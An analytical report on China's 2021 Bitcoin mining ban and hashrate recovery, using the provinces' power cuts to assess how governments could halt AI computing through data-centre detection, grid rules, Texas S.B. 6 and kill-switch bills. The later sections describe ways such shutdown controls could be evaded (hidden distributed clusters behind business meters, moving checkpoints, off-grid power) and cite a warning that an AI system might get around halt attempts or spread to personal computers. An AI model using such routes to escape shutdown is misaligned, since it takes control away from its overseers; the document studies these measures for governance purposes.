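### Zero in August and 22% in September

The Cambridge mining map shows no Bitcoin mining in China in July and August 2021, then 30.47 EH/s in September, or 22.29% of the world total. These months match those in the original announcement by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance and in South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*. An appendix to *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* dates the Cambridge values a month earlier.

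Cambridge's estimates of China's share, zero in August and 22% in September, cannot both be right. The Cambridge figures imply that the world total rose from about 121 EH/s in August to 137 in September, an increase of 16. If China gained 30 EH/s in that month, other countries must have lost 14 while miners elsewhere were expanding. It is much more likely that at least 14 EH/s of Chinese mining was already running in August and that the map had assigned it to other countries.

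Miners could have caused this by connecting to their pools through foreign proxies, servers that hide a user's location as virtual private networks do. Ireland and Germany together had 9.2% of the world's hashrate in August, about 11 EH/s, but Rauchs found little or no evidence of increased mining in either. The United States' share fell from 35.4% in August to 27.7% in September, or from 43 to 38 EH/s. Some of the machines counted as American in August may therefore have been in China. The Cambridge team's explanation is that miners used foreign proxies just after the ban, then grew more confident and switched to proxies inside China.

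The September figure would be too low if some Chinese miners were still using foreign proxies, and too high if machines abroad were connecting through Chinese ones. The map's bias towards pools with Chinese customers could also have raised it. But the October 2021 update covered 44% of the network, more than before, according to The Block's *Latest data shows the US now leads* (2021).

But disguised locations cannot explain the whole comeback. If 30 EH/s had been running secretly in China in early July, the rest of the world would have had only 55 EH/s, compared with 90 in May. Many of the machines mapped to China in September had probably been off at the low point and restarted during the summer. Cambridge considered a real comeback of this size unlikely within one month, but the miners had two or three months to restart.

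### Where the recovery came from

The hashrate stayed near 100 EH/s for the second half of July. By early September it had risen to about 130 EH/s, as much as 55% above its low, according to Fortune's *That Bitcoin ‘hash crash’ that happened when China cracked down on mining?* (2021). In mid-October it was still about 15% below the peak, DSHR wrote. It reached 180.5 EH/s in December, according to Forkast, so recovering from the seven-week fall took about five months.

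Miners outside China had a strong reason to expand. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) explains that a regional ban raises the expected earnings of miners elsewhere, because the network pays out a fixed number of new bitcoins per block however many machines compete for them. Their earnings rose only after the reset on 3 July, because until then each guess had the same chance of winning as before the shutdown. After the reset, a guess earned 39% more bitcoins on average. Hashrate Index's *The Hashrace Begins* (2021) reports that daily earnings per trillion guesses a second rose from $0.23 to $0.33.

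Chinese owners wanted to move their machines abroad but could not find enough space. Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Difficulty Adjustment Experiences 28% Drop, Largest Ever As Miners Exit China* estimated that miners were seeking sites for about 2.2 gigawatts of machinery, or 44 EH/s at the usual efficiency. Trucks carried machines across the border to Kazakhstan, and miners already established there received more calls from Chinese owners than they could handle, according to *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023). Kazakhstan's hashrate rose from perhaps 13 EH/s in April to 21.9 EH/s in August.

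The companies that published figures were slow to restart. BIT Mining, based in Shenzhen, had more than 50,000 Bitcoin machines in Xinjiang and Qinghai in April. The Block reports that by 28 July it had 3,819 running in Kazakhstan, with a combined 0.17 EH/s, and about 4,000 more there that were not yet running. Bit Digital was still shipping 14,500 machines to the United States. The Russian hosting company BitRiver had signed contracts with Chinese customers for 150 megawatts, enough for about 3 EH/s, but expected to connect them over the following four months. Its founder, Igor Runets, thought the shortage of sites could delay the network's full recovery.

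New machines arrived at the same time. Danni Zheng, a vice-president of BIT Mining, told Bloomberg that Chinese miners might have begun restarting their machines overseas, and that foreign buyers had recently received powerful models ordered early in the year. Judging by their daily earnings in early July, the latest models each made about 90 trillion guesses a second. If Bitmain delivered the 60,000 to 80,000 machines a month that Liu Fei said it was selling overseas in April, they alone would have added 11 to 14 EH/s over July and August. Hut 8, a Canadian company that ordered 11,090 machines from another maker in July, did not expect to have them running until December, so some deliveries surely came later.

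As a rough estimate from these figures, machines moved abroad probably supplied no more than about two-thirds of the early recovery by September, and perhaps less than a fifth. The Cambridge total for September was about 52 EH/s above the network's low. Restarts inside China may have supplied 15 to 30 EH/s of that gain, depending on how many mines had been running secretly in early July. That leaves 22 to 37 EH/s for the rest of the world, and new Bitmain machines could have supplied up to 14 EH/s of it.

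According to the Cambridge figures, hashrate outside China grew from 90 EH/s in May 2021 to 148 EH/s in January 2022, an increase of 58 EH/s. China's hashrate fell from 71 to 40 EH/s over the same period. Even if every machine missing from China was running abroad by January, those machines would account for only 31 EH/s of the increase. The other 27 EH/s must have come from new machines or from old ones that miners elsewhere had switched back on, unless Chinese mines had replaced some of the machines they sent away. In that case, relocated machines could have contributed more than 31 EH/s.

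## What the five provinces show about stopping computing by cutting power

All five provinces issued an order or a draft within four weeks of 21 May 2021, when Liu He's committee called for action against mining. But the time they gave mines to close ranged from a few hours to seven weeks. Inner Mongolia's closure notice came before the committee's statement, and only its draft penalties came after.

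| Province | Date of order | Days after 21 May | Time allowed | Who received it | Method | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia | 9 March (closure), 25 May (draft penalties) | 4, for the draft | Until the end of April | Local governments and mine owners | Owners to close their own mines | 45 mines closed by September |
| Xinjiang (Zhundong park only) | 9 June | 19 | Until 2 pm that day | Park officials | Suspension of mining | Many mines probably stopped that day |
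| Qinghai | 9 June | 19 | Progress report before 20 June | Local authorities | Closure, and a ban on supplying mines | No published count |
| Yunnan | Confirmed on 12 June | 22 | Until the end of June | Local energy departments | Inspection, and power cuts for unauthorised use | 246 power stations told to stop by the end of September |
| Sichuan | 18 June | 28 | Until 20 June for 26 sites | Local governments and state-owned power companies | Closure and disconnection | Many mines offline by 20 June |

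### Where the time went

Closing mines by cutting their power takes four steps. A government decides to close the mines, somebody finds them, the order reaches a person who can turn off the power, and that person turns it off. The steps can overlap. In Sichuan, State Grid was probably compiling its list of sites while officials were still discussing whether to act.

| Province | Deciding | Finding sites | Ordering | Disconnecting |
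|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia | Six months after officials had a list of 21 farms | Nine months for those 21 farms | 12 days from draft to final notice | Seven weeks allowed, and some mines took longer |
| Xinjiang (Zhundong) | 19 days | Probably no search needed | Hours | Hours, for many mines |
| Qinghai | 19 days | 11 days to report progress | Unknown | Unknown |
| Yunnan | About three weeks | Up to three and a half months | Days for one station, until August for others | At most a few days at one station, unknown elsewhere |
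| Sichuan | Four weeks | At most 16 days for the 26 sites | Within a day | Up to two days |

Deciding to cut the power usually took longer than cutting it. Sichuan issued its order 28 days after the committee's statement, and the deadline for the 26 sites came two days later. The 80,000-machine farm in Heishui then shut down in little more than a day. The accidental outage in April was even faster because nobody had to make a decision about mining.

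Finding disguised or scattered mines took longest and brought diminishing returns. The Heishui farm alone used more than half as much power as miners got from all 246 of Yunnan's stations. A government that only wants to stop most of the computing can therefore finish much sooner than one that wants to stop all of it. The search in Xinjiang was still going on in 2025, when the Communist Party investigated operators who had promoted their mining sites on TikTok and Rednote. A source told Harper that many miners then shut down voluntarily.

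### Which conditions made the cuts fast

Five conditions could explain why the cuts were so quick once they began: state-owned grids, existing customer records, officials accountable for the results, little legal recourse for miners, and an industry the state did not value. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

The evidence is strongest on customer records, because Sichuan offers a comparison within one province. Its registered and hidden mines faced the same officials, courts and national policy in the same month. Large registered sites closed within days, while at least one miner on direct supply was still running in July. Officials had little need to search for some of the registered mines, which they had once praised as model power consumers.

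The registered mines also had grid connections, so Sichuan alone cannot show whether the records or the connections mattered more. Inner Mongolia helps to separate the two, because a grid connection was not enough there when nobody knew what the customer did. Its 21 farms bought power through the grid company's market, but nobody had identified them as mines, and the search took nine months.

Pressure on officials probably mattered too, mainly for the decision to act. The Chinese government called mining "undesirable" in 2019, a label for industries that local governments should restrict or phase out, according to *Energy Demand Unawareness and the Popularity of Bitcoin* (2022). Mining continued, but two years later every major mining province responded within a month to one clause from a vice-premier's committee. Provinces were also under more pressure over energy by then, so the clause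 may not fully explain their response. Making officials accountable did not guarantee speed. Inner Mongolia made local leaders personally responsible for energy targets in March 2021, and some of its mines still missed the April deadline.

The order in which the provinces acted fits the idea that it is easier to close an industry nobody values. Inner Mongolia, which had missed its energy targets, acted first, and Sichuan, which had surplus hydropower to sell, acted last. But five cases are few, and the pattern applies only to when the provinces decided to act. Once Sichuan had decided, it closed its large sites about as fast as Zhundong did.

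State ownership of the grid may be a condition for stopping computing this way, but these cases can't show whether it is, because the state owned the grid companies in all five provinces. Sichuan offers a hint that ownership matters. Its order went directly to state-owned generators but not to private ones, and the miner who was still running in July bought his power from a private station.

Officials may also have acted more boldly because they did not expect lawsuits, but there is no direct evidence of this. No miner is known to have asked a court to block one of that summer's orders, and miners in Zhundong and Sichuan would hardly have had time to do so.

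Bitcoin mining was also easy to stop because no customer depended on any particular mine. Miners elsewhere kept the network running, so officials could cut power to a mine without arranging for anyone else to take over its work.

### How visible AI data centres are

Some researchers want governments to be able to stop AI computing at short notice. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) listed the technical measures this would need. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. They argue that shutting down AI systems is "relatively technically straightforward" if they run only in data centres. They do not cite the Chinese mining ban, but it supports their claim for large, known sites.

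Barnett and colleagues are much less confident that anyone could shut down an AI system that has spread to personal computers. They suggest research into last resorts such as switching off parts of the electrical grid. That would cut power to everyone in the area, which no Chinese province did to stop its miners.

The largest AI sites should be easier to find than Bitcoin mines were. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) reports that cloud data centres historically drew less than 100 megawatts each, while projections for AI training campuses run from 2,000 to 10,000 megawatts. The Bitcoin mines in Sichuan, which officials had to track down valley by valley, drew perhaps 2,400 megawatts in total, so one AI campus could use as much electricity as all of them together.

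A utility must know about such a site well in advance to supply it. In Texas, developers apply to ERCOT, which operates most of the state's grid and now studies large new sites in batches. Utility Dive reports that ERCOT expects to publish the transmission plan for its first batch in autumn 2027, more than a year after developers apply. A site that needs no grid connection can avoid this process, but satellites can readily detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, according to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026).

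Identifying a building as a data centre does not show what its computers are doing. Pilz and Heim (2023), in *Compute at Scale*, point out that a data centre may run AI alongside other services, and that data centres also handle banking, video streaming and much else. Cutting the power to a shared building would stop everything running there. Inspectors in Inner Mongolia had an easier problem, because they only had to work out which supposed data centres were really mines. Parshall cites research suggesting that the pattern of a facility's power use can distinguish training an AI model from running a finished one, which could help inspectors choose their targets.

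Developers could also spread a training run across many small sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) argues that this could undermine plans to keep a shutdown option. Today, even people who can download a model need specialised computers to run it at scale, and those computers are typically in central clusters where a government can intervene. If the model ran on a network of small machines owned by many people, there might be no central place to intervene.

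Parshall calculated how hard it would be to find a hidden network of this kind in the United States. The smallest clusters he considered have 16 Nvidia H100 chips and draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. A cluster with its own meter would stand out because it runs day and night. Parshall assumes that an operator could hide it behind the meter of a business that uses at least five times as much power, and he estimates that about 235,000 American sites are large enough.

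Suppose that inspectors visit n of N possible sites at random and that k of the sites contain a cluster. The chance of finding at least one is about

P = 1 − (1 − n/N)^k

A developer would need about 131 of these clusters to finish a training run of 10^26 calculations within two years. Setting P to 95% gives n = 235,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/131)), or about 5,300 visits. Over two years, that is about 2,650 visits a year, less than a tenth of the roughly 30,000 inspections the US workplace safety agency carries out annually, so Parshall considers it feasible.

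But this is the effort needed to find one cluster within two years, and finding one would not stop the other 130. Investigators might trace the rest through the owner, the technicians or the internet connection. With random visits alone, they would need to check nearly every site, which would take almost eight years at the safety agency's pace. Larger hidden clusters would be easier to find. Doing ten times as much training in one place would take about 20,000 chips and 32 megawatts, and only around fifty American industrial sites use enough power to hide that.

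Utilities have found small hidden loads before. In British Columbia in the early 2010s, cannabis growers were stealing electricity at perhaps 4,000 sites, each drawing about as much as one of Parshall's 16-chip clusters. The utility BC Hydro compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

### Backup generators and private power plants

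Data centres can keep running without the grid for a while. Pilz and Heim explain that batteries take over when grid power fails, and diesel generators start if the failure lasts longer than a couple of minutes. Developers may install less backup at sites used only for training, where an interruption delays the work but doesn't cut off customers.

Diesel would not last long at a large site. A generator burns about a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt data centre would need about 600,000 litres a day, or about 20 tanker trucks. A 2,000-megawatt campus would need 400 trucks a day. If a government disconnected such a site and stopped fuel deliveries, the tanks would probably be empty within days.

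A private power plant is a more lasting alternative to the grid. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) describes American data centres signing exclusive contracts with power producers because ordinary grid connections take too long. Reason (2026) reported that Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in January 2026 that would exempt electricity suppliers from federal regulation if they do not connect to the wider grid.

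An off-grid data centre resembles a Yunnan mine on direct supply, since the grid company has nothing to disconnect. Yunnan's power stations were hard to deal with mainly because they were small and there were hundreds of them. A plant that supplies hundreds of megawatts is easy to find and has an owner who can receive an order. Zhundong generated its own electricity, and many of its mines still seem to have stopped on the day of the order. With off-grid power, the government therefore has to order the plant's owner, rather than the grid company, to cut the supply. This may add little delay unless the owner refuses, in which case officials would have to enter the site or cut off its fuel.

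The size of AI campuses also makes it harder to cut their power quickly. *From Barrier to Bridge* argues that the grid and AI training centres have become tightly intertwined. Supply and demand on a grid have to match from moment to moment, so other customers could suffer if a campus drawing several thousand megawatts went offline at once. A grid operator would probably want to reduce the campus's load in stages, which might take hours instead of minutes.

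Computing on that scale can go offline within hours when it is spread over many sites. According to TheEnergyMag, two mining pools that mainly serve North America lost about 200 EH/s of reported hashrate in a short time in December 2025, probably for reasons unrelated to China. If the machines used 20 joules per trillion guesses, as efficient ones did then, they had been drawing about 4,000 megawatts.

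### Resuming from a checkpoint

Training a large AI model takes weeks or months, so developers regularly save the state of the run in a file called a checkpoint. After a power cut, they can restart from the latest one. If they save every hour, they lose half an hour of work on average in a sudden cut, plus the time it takes to restart the machines. Bitcoin mines lose no work, but in both cases the main effect of a cut is to stop computing while the power is off.

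A checkpoint also lets a developer move the work without moving the machines, whereas Chinese miners had to truck or fly their equipment to a new site. A full checkpoint for a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) might be 14 terabytes, which would take about three hours to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. The developer would then need a second cluster of suitable chips, and few organisations have a large one idle.

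Timing therefore matters more for AI than it did for Bitcoin. The nine days between the orders in Zhundong and Sichuan gave miners little chance to set up elsewhere, but would be ample time to send a checkpoint to another data centre. In distributed training, the other data centre may already have a copy of the model. Parshall explains that in one common method, DiLoCo, each cluster holds the whole model and periodically exchanges updates with the others. Cutting off one cluster would slow such a run but not end it.

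George and colleagues raise a similar concern about regulating AI's carbon emissions. They note that data centres may be harder to move than mining farms, but companies can send computing tasks to other facilities around the world. For Bitcoin, they estimate that growth in US mining cancelled out about a third of the ban's effect on electricity use.

### The Texas rule on large customers

Texas already has a law about cutting power to data centres, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025. It contains three separate arrangements for reducing the load of large customers. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* describes the law more broadly, as a "kill switch" that lets the grid operator disconnect large users remotely.

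| Arrangement | Who is covered | Notice | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory cuts | Customers on high-voltage transmission lines, connected after 31 December 2025 | No minimum, but the utility must confer with the customer where feasible | The utility can cut the load when ERCOT orders emergency cuts |
| Backup power | New or expanded sites above 75 megawatts with generators for at least half their demand | "Reasonable notice" | The customer must run its generators or reduce its load |
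| Paid service | Customers of at least 75 megawatts that volunteer | At least 24 hours | The customer stays off until the emergency ends or it can safely return |

The mandatory cuts apply during "firm load shed", the stage of a power shortage when utilities must disconnect customers to keep the grid from collapsing. Before connecting a new customer, the utility must have a procedure for cutting that customer's load and must install any equipment this requires. Certain critical industrial plants and natural gas facilities are exempt. The state's Public Utility Commission can lower the 75-megawatt threshold for new sites. The commission's detailed connection standards were still a proposal in March 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (2026).

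The law also covers some data centres that take power directly from a plant next door. A new site above the threshold needs approval to share an existing power plant's connection, and the Public Utility Commission of Texas can require it to reduce its load during certain events. The commission's *16 TAC §25.205* (2026) sets out the procedure. In August 2026 the commission applied the law to a data centre beside a wind farm. It decided that one customer at the site should not stay online in an emergency while another had its power cut, Utility Dive reported.

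For new sites, Texas has dealt in advance with most of the problems that slowed the Chinese provinces. The utility knows where the customer is and has a procedure and the equipment for reducing the customer's load. The state does not need to own the utility, because the law also binds private utilities.

The law does not allow anyone to cut off a data centre because of what it is computing. It covers power shortages, and customers get their electricity back afterwards. The backup arrangement is meant to free up electricity for others, so it lets a data centre keep computing on its own generators. The connection standards are meant "to support business development in this state", while Chinese officials in 2021 took a very different view of Bitcoin mining. But the equipment would work the same way if a later law allowed its use in an AI emergency.

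### Who could order an AI shutdown

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains that no federal law in the United States sets up a general system for stopping AI. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, examined forty AI governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping AI systems. He proposes giving authorities emergency power to order a stop at the infrastructure level. He also warns that stopping an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere, and that an AI system might get around attempts to halt it.

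A government can still act very quickly without such a system. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to block foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, one of which it had released to the public three days earlier. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to do so. Anthropic disputed the government's reasons but complied, and the public model became available worldwide again on 1 July.

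That was faster than in any of the Chinese provinces, and it happened in a country where companies can and do sue the government. This suggests that a government can stop computing quickly even where courts are not weak. But the order covered two products of one company, and a company facing the closure of its whole business would have more reason to resist. The order worked without a power cut because Anthropic controlled access to the models and was willing to obey. Cutting the power would matter most if a company refused to obey or had lost control of its system.

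Two proposals from 2026 would settle in advance who can order a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous. The companies would have to build the technical means to do this, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). In Britain, Labour MP Alex Sobel's proposed amendment to a cybersecurity bill would allow regulations empowering a minister to order the shutdown of data centres themselves during an AI emergency, according to the text ControlAI published as *Alex Sobel's amendment*.

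Halting AI development would take much more than a fast power cut. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a halt would have to be global and last for years, and says that it has no perfect historical analogy. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China, but acknowledged that the political will for it does not yet exist.
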